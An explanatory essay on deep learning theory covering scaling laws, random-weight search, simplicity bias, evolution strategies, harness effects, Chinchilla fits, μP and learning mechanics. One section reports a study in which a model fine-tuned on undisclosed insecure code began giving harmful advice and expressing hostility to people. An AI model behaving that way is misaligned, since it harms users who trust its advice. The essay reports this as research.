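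A small difference in scaling exponents can make a large difference to the computation two architectures need. Suppose that the loss of architecture A falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the computation used in training, that the loss of architecture B falls in proportion to C^(−0.06), and that the two losses are equal at C = 1. To match B trained with computation C, A needs C^1.2. That is ten times as much as B uses at C = 10⁵, and a hundred times as much at C = 10¹⁰. If A had started with a lower loss, it would do better than B in small tests and worse in large ones. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) reports that the same form of scaling law holds across architectures, datasets and training algorithms, but that the exponents depend on details of the set-up.

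This makes it harder to explain where past progress in AI came from. In the example, how many times more efficient B is depends on the scale. An improvement that looks minor in a small test may account for most of the gain in a large model, so adding up the results of small tests could badly underestimate what better algorithms contributed. Better algorithms can even contribute more than hardware. Nielsen's example is factoring integers, where human understanding of the problem has brought far more progress than Moore's law.

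Image recognition allows a cleaner comparison of architectures. A convolutional network has spatial symmetry built in, while a vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and has to learn more about how they relate. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) compares several networks of both kinds by how well their internal activity matches recordings from primate brains. The fully convolutional ResNets and EfficientNets matched well even before training and needed less computation to improve. The vision transformer needed more data, but the differences shrank when there was enough of it.

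This result concerns how closely models match primate brains, which is different from how accurately they recognise objects. The split in efficiency also isn't simply between convolution and attention, because ConvNeXt, which uses convolutions, fell into the less efficient group with the vision transformer.

On this evidence, a well-chosen architecture mainly saves data and computation, which can be decisive where data are scarce. Nielsen quotes the DeepMind researcher Danilo Rezende, who credits rapid progress in protein folding to combining such built-in knowledge with machine learning. Rezende says the bitter lesson applies more in fields where people's knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

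All of these architectures are deep stacks of adjustable matrices trained with gradients. The comparisons show that a theory need not be about attention in particular, but they can't show that it would cover entirely different systems.

### Networks found by guessing

Replacing gradient descent is a more drastic change, and a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives a reason to try it. They gave the photographs in CIFAR-10 random labels, and an image network still learned every label in the training set, with only moderately more computation than the correct labels required. So the network can represent useless solutions as well as good ones. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) point out in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* that something must therefore lead the same network to a good solution when the labels are real.

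Many researchers gave the credit to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a few examples at a time. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) challenged this with a method called guess and check, which redraws all the weights at random until a setting fits the training images. The method doesn't use the slope or favor some fitting solutions over others.

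Chiang and colleagues trained LeNet, an early convolutional network, with over 10,000 weights, to sort handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 photographs into two classes. The training sets had between 2 and 32 images, and the test set had 10,000. Fitting the training images did not guarantee good test results, since they confirmed that some settings of the weights classify every training image correctly and every test image wrongly. Yet the networks found by guessing weights did about as well on the test images as those found by SGD. They proposed the *volume hypothesis*, that among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that also do well on new data take up far more volume than those that don't.

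The training sets had to be tiny, because a classifier that labels images by coin toss gets 16 right with a probability of 1 in 65,536, and 32 right with a probability of 1 in 4.3 billion. For 100 to 1,000 images, Chiang and colleagues switched to methods that make random changes to the weights and keep those that help. These methods also did about as well as SGD, but the researchers acknowledge in the slides for a talk that they don't directly test the volume hypothesis.

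According to the slides, guessing and SGD perform similarly only when researchers compare networks with similar training losses. Without that restriction, SGD does much better, because most of the networks that guessing finds have a higher training loss even though they classify every training image correctly.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and traced the apparent tie to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1, which are unusually large and make the network's outputs large. In a two-class problem, an example gives a training signal of strength 1/(1 + e^z), where z is the margin by which the correct class is ahead. The signal is 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.000045 at a margin of 10. Because the outputs were so large, SGD almost stopped learning once it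 had classified the training images correctly.

Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guessing averaged 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that engineers normally use, SGD's average rose to 96.3%. Guessing's average didn't change, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of this kind of network by the same number scales the outputs without changing which class scores highest.

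Chance is 50%, so guessing gets most of the way to a perfect score, and SGD removes nearly four-fifths of the remaining errors. The architecture makes good solutions common even without help from the update rule, but gradient descent finds better ones than a random draw does. Peleg and Hein also found that widening the network improved SGD's results but hardly affected guessing, while adding layers made both worse. They attribute the benefit of width to SGD, which finds solutions with larger margins in wider networks.

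These results answer part of Sutton's complaint that nothing in gradient descent favours solutions that carry over to new problems. In these experiments, something in gradient descent favoured solutions that carried over, at least to new images of the same kind.

Recent proofs indicate that the answer depends on the network. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues studied networks that learn to reconstruct a matrix with a simple structure from measurements that would be too few to determine an arbitrary matrix. For instance, if a two-by-two matrix has proportional rows, the first row is 1 and 2, and the second begins with 3, then the missing number must be 6. They proved that guessing gets worse as the network gets wider, until it is no better than ignoring the data. In a two-layer version, each number in the reconstructed matrix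 is a sum of many random terms. In a very wide network these numbers are almost independent, so a guess that gets three of them right is hardly more likely to get the fourth right. They also proved that, for networks of a certain kind, guessing improves with depth until it is perfect. Gradient descent did well in all their experiments.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more favourable result for guessing. Suppose that a small network of width w and depth d could explain the data, but researchers pick at random from all the networks of width W and depth D that fit n examples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error rate is at most

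wdWD / n

A network of width 1,000 and depth 10 has about 9 million weights. If a network of width 10 and depth 3 would have been enough, the numerator is only 300,000, because a small network can be embedded in a large one in an enormous number of ways. The bound then becomes useful after hundreds of thousands of examples instead of millions. This bound also gets worse as W grows, which is compatible with the finding that width can hurt a guesser. Madhow and Wang call their method the "dumbest possible" learning rule and add that nobody could feasibly run it.

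### Simplicity bias

Guessing works as well as it does because of *simplicity bias*: when someone sets a network's weights at random, any given simple function is far more likely to come up than any given complex one. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) demonstrates this with a network that has seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and one output. There are 128 possible inputs, so a function is a table of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2^128 such tables, or about 3 × 10^38. The network can express almost all of them. If they were equally likely, random draws would practically never produce the same one twice. In fact some tables come up again and again, and all of these are highly compressible. The probability of a function f is roughly bounded by

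P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b are constants and K(f) stands for a practical estimate of Kolmogorov complexity.

Complex functions outnumber simple ones, and the bias toward simplicity has to overcome this. There are about 2^K functions with a complexity of K bits, so there are about 2^80 times as many 100-bit functions as 20-bit ones. Choosing functions uniformly at random would therefore almost never produce a simple one. If a network is 2^80 times less likely to produce any particular 100-bit function than any particular 20-bit one, the two groups come up equally often.

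These observations don't prove that the bias causes good performance on new data. Testing that requires changing the bias and measuring the effect. Mingard, Rees and colleagues did this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), using networks with the tanh activation function, in which the bias gets weaker as the random starting weights get larger. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them with equal probability does no better than chance on the test half.

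With small starting weights, the networks did well when the target function was simple. With weights eight times as large, they did much worse, and on very complex targets every network did badly. The larger weights weakened the bias toward simple functions. It still made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but this was not enough to make up for the greater number of complex ones.

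This experiment may have changed two things, because the starting weights also affect SGD directly, as Peleg and Hein found. Mingard and colleagues partly address this objection. They used how often random weights produce each function, and how well that function fits the data, to calculate which functions SGD should find. The results closely matched the networks they had trained.

The 2020 study by Mingard and colleagues applied the same idea to more realistic data. They trained a network on 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, then recorded how it labelled 100 test images. There are about 10^30 ways to label those 100 images. They repeated the training up to a million times to estimate how often SGD arrived at each labelling. Then they estimated how often a random network that fits the training images would produce the same labelling. A Bayesian would calculate this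 second probability if their only initial preference were the one built into the architecture.

The two sets of probabilities were close. The same few dozen labellings accounted for 90% of the total probability in each case. Labellings that appeared in both samples made up 97.7% of what SGD produced. SGD made 1.88% errors on average and the Bayesian procedure 1.61%. Other optimizers and small networks for clothing images and film reviews gave broadly similar results. Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD is not the main source of the preference for good solutions.

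They couldn't guess weights until a network classified all 10,000 images correctly, because even if each label had an independent 99% chance of being correct, all 10,000 would be correct only once in about 4 × 10^43 tries. They instead used an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and Peleg and Hein object that it doesn't apply to practical ones. The tasks also had only two classes. Nobody has made the same comparison for a language model.

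The 2025 paper helps reconcile these results by separating the question of why large networks generalise at all from the question of why one network generalises better than another. Simplicity bias is a good answer to the first question, because it explains why the solutions that fit tend to be good. It explains little about the effects of the optimizer, the learning rate or the shape of the network, which may determine whether a product is useless or good. It also can't explain how anyone finds a good solution in a reasonable time, since random guessing has the same bias and would never finish. Gradient descent explains how a computer reaches such a solution.

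### Following the slope without calculating it

If gradient descent matters mainly because it finds solutions, other methods of search might do the same job. Evolution strategies are the best-tested alternative for language models. They start from the current weights w, make N copies with small random changes σε, measure how well each copy does, and move the weights towards the changes that did best. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) gives the update as

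w ← w + (α/N) Σ Rᵢεᵢ

where Rᵢ is the normalised score of copy i and α sets the size of the step. No step requires calculus, so the method works even on networks whose gradients don't exist.

Evolution strategies still follow the gradient. If the score is −(w − 3)² and w is 0, the slope is 6, towards higher w. Changing w to 0.1 and −0.1 gives scores of −8.41 and −9.61. The difference of 1.2 over a distance of 0.2 gives the same slope of 6. With more weights the estimate becomes noisy, because each copy changes every weight at once. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, prove that in very large networks the expected update approaches the true gradient if the random changes are small enough.

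Most of the evidence comes from models that gradient descent has already trained. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) further trained seven such models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. They compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO, two standard forms of reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

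| Model | Before | Best of PPO and GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

They needed only 30 copies per step, although the models have up to 8 billion weights. This may be because pretraining leaves a model so close to many good solutions that even crude search finds one. If so, the experiment shows how much pretraining had already done using ordinary gradients.

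Another reason for caution is that *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) criticises the Countdown work for relying mostly on one dataset and not thoroughly analysing how models degrade as training continues. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities as a network learns new ones.

Sarkar and colleagues trained a language model from scratch with evolution strategies. The model was a recurrent network that used only 8-bit integers, which make ordinary gradient training difficult. With the largest population, 1,048,576 copies, it reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer they trained with ordinary SGD.

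The result is striking, but it isn't a controlled test of the update rule, because the architecture and the number format also changed. The transformer used plain SGD instead of Adam, which Vaswani and colleagues used. Both models were also very weak. For comparison, gzip compresses Wikipedia to about 2.6 bits per byte, although that is a different text. The winning method has to evaluate a million altered networks for each update, while backpropagation needs one forward pass and one backward pass. Sarkar and colleagues found that pretraining requires large populations, so the method can't simply use fewer altered networks.

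Evolution strategies therefore show that a theory doesn't have to include backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients, but not that it could leave out gradients altogether. The guessing experiments come closer to showing that, but only for problems with a few dozen examples.

### Changing only the data

The random-label experiment changed the data and kept the rest of the recipe. Training succeeded with both real and random labels, but nothing the network learned from random labels could help with new photographs. Mingard and colleagues' study of 128 inputs runs the same test more gradually, with one network doing well or badly depending on how simple the target is. Averaged over all possible targets, their biased networks would do no better than a learner that picks every function with equal probability. A preference for simplicity helps because the data people care about have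 structure, a fact about the world that isn't part of the recipe.

The AI engineer James Betker goes much further, claiming that models trained on the same dataset converge, whatever their architecture. If he is right, the theory doesn't need to specify a transformer or any other architecture, as long as the network is large enough and trains for long enough.

Some evidence suggests that different recipes converge on similar results. More data reduced the differences between convolutional and other vision networks, and different optimizers arrived at mostly the same few labellings of handwritten digits. But Tay and colleagues found that architecture changes how performance scales, so networks that would eventually converge might still differ widely at any affordable scale.

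Betker's claim also depends on what "converge" means. Two networks can reach the same loss and still work differently inside. One network trained on sums of two-digit numbers might store a table of answers, while another learns to carry. Both would score perfectly on two-digit sums, but only the second could add longer numbers. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that training data often fail to determine a single solution, so networks that perform equally well in training can behave differently elsewhere.

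In their 2024 "Platonic representation" hypothesis, Huh and colleagues propose that capable networks increasingly represent things in the same way because they are all modelling the same world. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite it in support of the view that learned algorithms reflect the world and not just the network, but also point to contrary evidence. The hypothesis doesn't settle the question about the recipe in any case, because networks could represent objects similarly and still use those representations differently, and the networks that researchers compare usually have similar recipes and overlapping data.

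The amount of data can also change which solution a learner prefers. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues explain this with singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks. For n training examples, the theory gives each type of solution a cost of approximately

nL + λ ln n

where L is its average loss and λ measures its complexity. A Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the lower cost. Suppose that a simple solution has a loss that is 0.01 higher than that of a complex one, but a λ that is lower by 10. The simple solution wins until 0.01n exceeds 10 ln n, which happens at about 9,100 examples. Then the complex one takes over, although the recipe hasn't changed. SGD may not behave exactly like a Bayesian, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite studies of small language models that show a similar progression. The models first learn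 which word tends to follow which, then longer sequences, and later more abstract patterns such as matching brackets.

The Olmo 3 data mixtures and the reordered chess games described earlier also changed a model's strengths while the recipe stayed the same. But these experiments don't show that the recipe is unimportant, because they didn't vary it.

### One set of weights, two scores

A trained model usually runs inside a *harness*, a program that builds its prompts, passes on its actions and controls which parts of its earlier work it can access. The harness is not part of the training recipe or the weights.

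In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's puzzle tests, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to find its way through unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, and 99.9% with a harness that uses context-management features OpenAI designed. ARC Prize considers the lower score the fair one for comparing models.

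The extra 37 points come from the combination of the model and the harness, since the same harness around an untrained network would presumably achieve nothing. Similarly, a person who can multiply eight-digit numbers on paper but not in their head needs both the paper and their knowledge of arithmetic. A weaker model might gain much less from the same harness, and two scores for one model on one test can't show how general the effect is.

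The result is still a problem for both the view that intelligence lies in the weights and the view that it lies in the training recipe. Neither fully determines how well the model copes with a new environment, because that also depends on how the harness manages the model's memory during the test, after training has ended. Under Chollet's definition, the whole running system acquires the new skill, so a complete theory would have to cover how a model's memory works during use as well as how training produced the model.

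### How wide the theory has to be

If these experiments point to a theory, it covers a wider class of learners than transformers trained by backpropagation. This class consists of large adjustable networks in which simple functions are common, with an update rule that can follow a gradient or a good estimate of one. When trained on structured data, these networks tend to find solutions that also work on new data from the same source. The class includes both the transformer and the integer-only recurrent network.

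This is close to the broad statement suggested earlier as the counterpart of natural selection, with simplicity bias added as the reason it works. It also explains why so many settings in a recipe can change without ruining the result. But the best evidence for the bias comes from small networks that sort inputs into two classes, and at the scale of language models every successful method has used or approximated gradients.

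The wider theory also leaves out computational efficiency, which engineers care about most. Guess and check belongs to nearly the same class but will never produce a language model. Transformers and backpropagation matter because they find good solutions with a feasible amount of computation, and the amount needed can differ by a factor of a million between two members of the class.

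## What can be predicted from the recipe without training

To meet the prediction condition, a theory must tell an engineer how well a particular system will do, not only which kinds of system can learn. Researchers can now forecast the loss accurately, but only after training smaller models with the same recipe. Their forecasts of what a model will be able to do are much less reliable.

### A formula for the loss

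In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, and fitted a formula to their final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what people will write next. The second term is the loss added by a finite network, and the third is the loss added by finite text. The exponents α and β set how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow. All five constants come from fitting the formula to finished training runs.

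Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 of these runs from a published graph and fitted the constants again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

DeepMind's Chinchilla has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per weight. The network term is then 0.0815 and the text term is 0.0752, so the predicted loss is 1.97 nats per token. A model with this loss gives the actual next token a geometric average probability of about 14%. Doubling both the network and the text takes four times the computation but lowers the predicted loss only to 1.94.

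Engineers can also use the formula to compare designs. A network four times as large as Chinchilla, trained on a quarter of the text, would need the same computation, but its predicted loss is 1.99. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase network size and the amount of text at the same rate.

Their original constants were wrong, however, because the program that fitted them averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, and so stopped too early. Those constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per weight, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. Besiroglu and colleagues also estimate that margins of error as narrow as those reported would have required about 600,000 training runs. The refitted constants give a ratio of about 20. They also raise E from 1.69 to 1.82 nats, which would increase the earlier estimate of the information in 140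 billion tokens from 43 GB to 46 GB.

The practical advice has held up better than the constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the original guidance on network size and amount of text survived various changes to the analysis. But *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that the choice of formula, training set-up and fitting method can significantly change the conclusions.

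The formula also fails at extremes. With no training text, it gives an infinite loss, although a model that assigns equal probability to each of 37,000 tokens has a loss of 10.5 nats. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fitted badly for five runs with less than half a token per weight.

### How far ahead the formula works

The best test of a forecast is to publish it before the result exists. Marin, an open research project, did this for Delphi, a set of models trained with one recipe at many sizes. The largest had 25 billion weights and trained on 600 billion tokens. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the documentation for one of the models, the team used the smaller models to forecast the largest one's final loss. The forecast was within 0.2% of the result and used a three-hundredth of the computation.

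At Chinchilla's size, the refitted formula implies that an error of 0.2% in the loss corresponds to only about 15% more or less computation. An error of 2% would correspond to a fivefold difference in computation, because the loss falls so slowly at that scale.

Because of this sensitivity, a formula that fits small models well may not forecast well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of training runs from earlier studies, fitted the formula in the standard way, then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest computation in the data, the fits gave estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of the difference arose because the standard method had not found the best fit. But in an artificial example, the estimates from two fits that were both within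 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the whole range of forecasts from near-best fits, and they provide an algorithm that calculates guaranteed limits for that range.

None of these forecasts comes from the recipe alone, because they depend on constants measured by training. Similarly, an engineer might measure how far a spring stretches under small weights to predict how far it will stretch under a larger one. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, report that no existing framework can reliably calculate the exponents in advance for realistic systems. The exponents probably depend mostly on the structure of the data, but may also depend on the architecture and the optimizer.

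### Settings that carry over to larger networks

Theory has contributed more to the choice of training settings. A learning rate that works well in a small network often works badly in a large one, and training a large model dozens of times to find a better value is too expensive. *Maximal update parametrisation*, or μP, is a set of rules for rescaling the settings as a network gets wider, so that the best values before rescaling stay nearly the same.

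Consider a neuron that adds up inputs from n other neurons, each of size about 1. Engineers usually start with random weights of size about 1/√n, so that positive and negative contributions mostly cancel and the total stays near 1. The Adam optimizer then changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η. These changes don't cancel, because they all push the neuron's output in the direction that lowers the loss. Together they change the output by about

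n × η

With a learning rate of 0.001, the output changes by about 1 when there are 1,000 inputs, but by about 16 when there are 16,000. To keep the change the same size, the learning rate for these weights must fall in inverse proportion to the number of inputs. If the best rate at a width of 256 is 0.008, the rule gives 0.0005 at a width of 4,096. The first and last layers need different rules, which researchers can derive by the same kind of reasoning.

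Greg Yang and colleagues tested μP in 2022 by training transformers of several widths on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. With the usual settings, the best learning rate fell as the networks got wider. Under μP it stayed nearly constant, so an engineer could have found the best rate for the widest network by testing a narrow one. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, Jamie Simon compares this to testing a small model of a bridge, which is informative only if the engineer knows how strength and stress change with size.

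μP turns part of the trial and error in a recipe into a calculation, though engineers still have to find the best rate for the small network by experiment. The theory behind it also concerns networks of unlimited width, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't fully explain why it works so well at practical sizes. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, an essay from April 2026, describes μP as perhaps the clearest application of modern deep learning theory, and notes that some people would call it the only one.

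### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues think μP is part of a larger theory, which they call *learning mechanics*. Mechanics describes how forces move objects through space, and they think a theory of training should describe how gradients move a network through the space of its possible weights. They offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging: models with exact mathematical solutions, simplifications in very large networks, simple empirical laws such as scaling laws, an understanding of hyperparameters, and behaviour shared by very different systems.

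One solvable model has just two weights. The network multiplies its input by a and then by b, while the correct answer multiplies the input by s. If a and b start equal, the training steps are very small and the loss is half the squared error, the product u = ab changes at the rate

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The product u grows slowly at first because it is small, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches the target s. Starting from 0.001, it gets halfway to a target of 2 after 1.9 units of time, but takes 3.5 units to get halfway to a target of 1. In larger networks of this kind, with suitable starting weights, each pattern in the data follows its own copy of the equation. We can therefore calculate, without training the network, that it will learn strong patterns before weak ones and that each will seem to appear suddenly.

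Theorists can also make exact calculations about very wide networks by treating them as infinitely wide. How engineers scale the starting weights determines whether training is "lazy" or "rich". In lazy training, the weights barely move and mathematicians can solve the whole course of training, but the network doesn't develop new internal features. In rich training it does, but the mathematics is harder. Practical networks need to learn features, so the rich case matters more, even though theorists understand it less well.

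The best example of an empirical law, apart from scaling laws, concerns how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. If the loss for a single weight is ½hw², one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature h of 19, the multiplier is −0.9, so w jumps from side to side but shrinks. With a curvature of 21, the multiplier is −1.1 and the jumps grow. They grow whenever h exceeds 2/η, which is 20 here. When researchers trained three architectures on CIFAR-10, using all the training images at every step, the largest curvature rose to about 2/η and stayed there. The learning rate was therefore enough to predict the trained network's largest curvature.

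Simon and colleagues argue that some behaviour recurs across systems. They cite image generators with different architectures that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random starting point. If the outcome doesn't depend on most details of the recipe, a theory can leave them out.

The proposed theory would cover averages and other coarse statistics of training, internal representations, final weights and performance. It doesn't include a definition of intelligence. Simon and colleagues compare the theory to physics, and research on the mechanisms inside trained networks to biology. They place a model's capabilities, personality and goals at a third level, psychology, which they consider the furthest from their own work.

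Simon and colleagues also answer several arguments that such a theory is impossible or pointless. One is that decades of research have failed to produce one. They reply that deep learning's practical success is recent and that researchers can now test ideas quickly on systems where they can measure every weight. They admit that the models they understand are primitive compared with language models, but say that μP has proved useful without a complete theory. Some sceptics say the field needs a theory of data instead, and Simon and colleagues say it needs both. These are good reasons to keep trying, but only the successful predictions are evidence that the theory will work.

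### Why critics distrust the older theory

*The paper that killed deep learning theory* credits the random-label experiment with ending the field's optimism. Classical theory guarantees that the error on new data will be at most the training error plus a penalty for the network's capacity. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels has a training error of zero, but it is wrong on 90% of new images because it can only guess among ten classes. The penalty must therefore be at least 90 percentage points. It depends only on the network and the number of examples, so it is just as large when the labels are correct, which makes the guarantee useless.

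*The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, a series of essays on the forum LessWrong, makes a broader version of the complaint. It argues that classical learning theory rests on mistaken assumptions, measures the wrong quantities and has the wrong goals, and that a useful theory will probably build on singular learning theory.

The case for singular learning theory rests on its measure of complexity, the λ that appeared earlier in the cost nL + λ ln n. Near a best setting of the weights, the share of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as

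ε^λ

If the loss is w², the weight can vary by √ε in either direction (±0.01 for ε = 0.0001), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the weight can vary by the fourth root of ε (±0.1 for the same ε), so λ is 1/4. Standard statistics counts 1/2 for every weight, but two weights that affect the loss only through their product have a combined λ of 1/2. λ therefore depends on how a particular solution uses its weights, so a huge network can have a simple solution.

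This is an advantage over counting weights. But the theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner, and its results so far mostly concern how small models develop during training. It has not yet produced a forecast comparable to Marin's. Simon and colleagues think the theory's supporters are pursuing the same goal with different tools.

*Deep Learning Is Not so Mysterious or Different* defends some of the older mathematics. It argues that long-standing methods already explain why large networks generalise, if theorists replace hard limits on what a network can represent with soft preferences among solutions. In one simple bound of this kind, the penalty depends on the number of bits K needed to describe the particular trained network:

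penalty = √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of examples and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, a network with a 1,000-bit description has a penalty of about 8 percentage points. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels needs about 166,000 bits, and its penalty exceeds 100 points, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee. Random labels are therefore no objection to this bound. But nobody can calculate K until training has produced the network, so the bound isn't a forecast.

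*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* also criticises theorists for inventing separate explanations for curiosities such as grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. There is often little evidence that these effects occur in real applications. Explaining an effect after someone has found it is also much easier than predicting it.

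### Abilities that the loss does not reveal

A low loss doesn't translate directly into the abilities people use language models for. Marin's team forecasts test scores in two steps. It first predicts the probability a model will give to correct answers, then converts this into the share of questions answered correctly, using an S-shaped curve fitted to other developers' models. The probability improves smoothly, but below about 10²¹ training operations the scores stay near chance, so they don't reflect the improvement.

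A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a solution has 20 tokens, and that the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct solution is p²⁰:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a correct solution |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Measuring p would show steady progress that could be extrapolated, even if the ability seemed to appear from almost nothing when judged by complete solutions alone.

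But the second step fits a curve to results from models that already have the ability, so it can't predict when an ability that no model has will first appear. In 2025, Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined published results on the relationship between loss and test scores. They found that a simple trend fitted well in only a minority of cases, and that apparently harmless changes to the set-up could alter the trend.

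A model can also gain an ability while its average loss barely changes. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a difficult calculation, and that the model's loss on these tokens falls from 5 nats to zero. The average loss then falls by 0.00005 nats. An error of 0.2% in a loss of 1.97 is about 80 times as large, so a prediction as accurate as Marin's would still not show whether the model had learned to calculate. Post-training makes abilities even harder to predict, because it can greatly improve mathematics scores without enlarging the network, as it did for Olmo 3.

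### Dispositions that nobody predicted

Developers also want to predict how a model will tend to behave, but a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues shows how little they can infer about this from the recipe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on coding requests where the answers contained security flaws that the assistant didn't mention. The training examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave harmful advice and expressed hostility towards people when users asked about subjects unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues named this *emergent misalignment*.

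In the control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The model learned to write insecure code without the broader change in behaviour. The two versions had the same architecture and update rule and trained on similar amounts of similar code. A scaling law can't predict the difference in their behaviour, because N and D are the same for both.

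One possible explanation is that the first set of examples fits both an assistant that writes bad code but is otherwise helpful and one that is generally malicious. The loss on those examples doesn't distinguish the two, so which one training favours depends on what the model has already learned from human writing. Making the prediction would require a theory of how an existing model generalises from new data, and nobody currently has one.

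### Present ignorance and limits in principle

These failures don't show that prediction is impossible. Nobody has given a reason why scaling exponents can't be predicted before they are measured, or why a better theory couldn't connect training examples with dispositions. Other things, such as which facts a model will know, can't be predicted from the recipe even in principle, because they depend on the training data. And if the random seed affects some behaviour, a theory that ignores the seed can give only probabilities for it.

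Stephen Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), argues for a stricter limit. A process is *computationally irreducible* if the only way to find out what it does is to run every step. Wolfram thinks machine learning works by finding irreducible processes that happen to do what the task requires, and he concludes that there will be no general mathematical science of it.

Wolfram's evidence comes from systems much simpler than neural networks. In one, every cell in a grid follows one of two fixed rules, and the aim is to arrange the rules so that a pattern starting from a single cell survives for exactly 50 steps. Wolfram changed the rule in one randomly chosen cell at a time and kept the changes that didn't make the result worse. The search easily found solutions, and different random sequences found different ones. He could construct a simple solution by placing the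 second rule in one well-chosen cell, but the search normally arrived at complicated patterns that he could not explain.

Wolfram's experiments show that a search can succeed without finding anything a person would understand, but they don't prove that no shortcut exists. He infers irreducibility largely from how complicated the patterns look, and, as with logical depth, nobody can usually rule out a faster route to the same result. His systems are also small, and he trained many of them by random changes instead of gradient descent.

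Even if Wolfram is right about the details, coarse predictions may still be possible. No one can follow every molecule in a gas, but physicists can predict its pressure. Wolfram describes this as an important loophole. He says that irreducible systems always contain pockets where simple laws hold, and mentions the smooth curves that large networks produce in training. He doubts whether such laws will reveal anything about the information processing inside. This doubt fits the present state of the theory, since scaling laws predict the loss but not how a model reaches its answers. *Windows on Theory's The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* also expresses a strong suspicion that no full theory exists, and compares training to teaching a student a skill.

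### Whether such a theory would replace the recipe

If learning mechanics succeeds, the recipe will probably no longer count as the compact theory. Simon and colleagues point out that engineers built steam engines before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics, which later explained much more than engines. The plans for a steam engine are not a theory of heat, and a transformer recipe would likewise be one application of a theory that explains why it works, which parts matter and how changing them affects the result. The recipe would still be the shorter set of instructions for building a model.

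But the new theory would not automatically be a theory of intelligence. It could predict how fast the loss will fall without explaining why a low loss should produce reasoning, or what counts as reasoning. Kosoy's theory of agents starts instead with what an agent should be able to achieve in a given environment. Someone would have to connect the two theories before anyone could use a calculation about gradients to predict how capable an agent will be.

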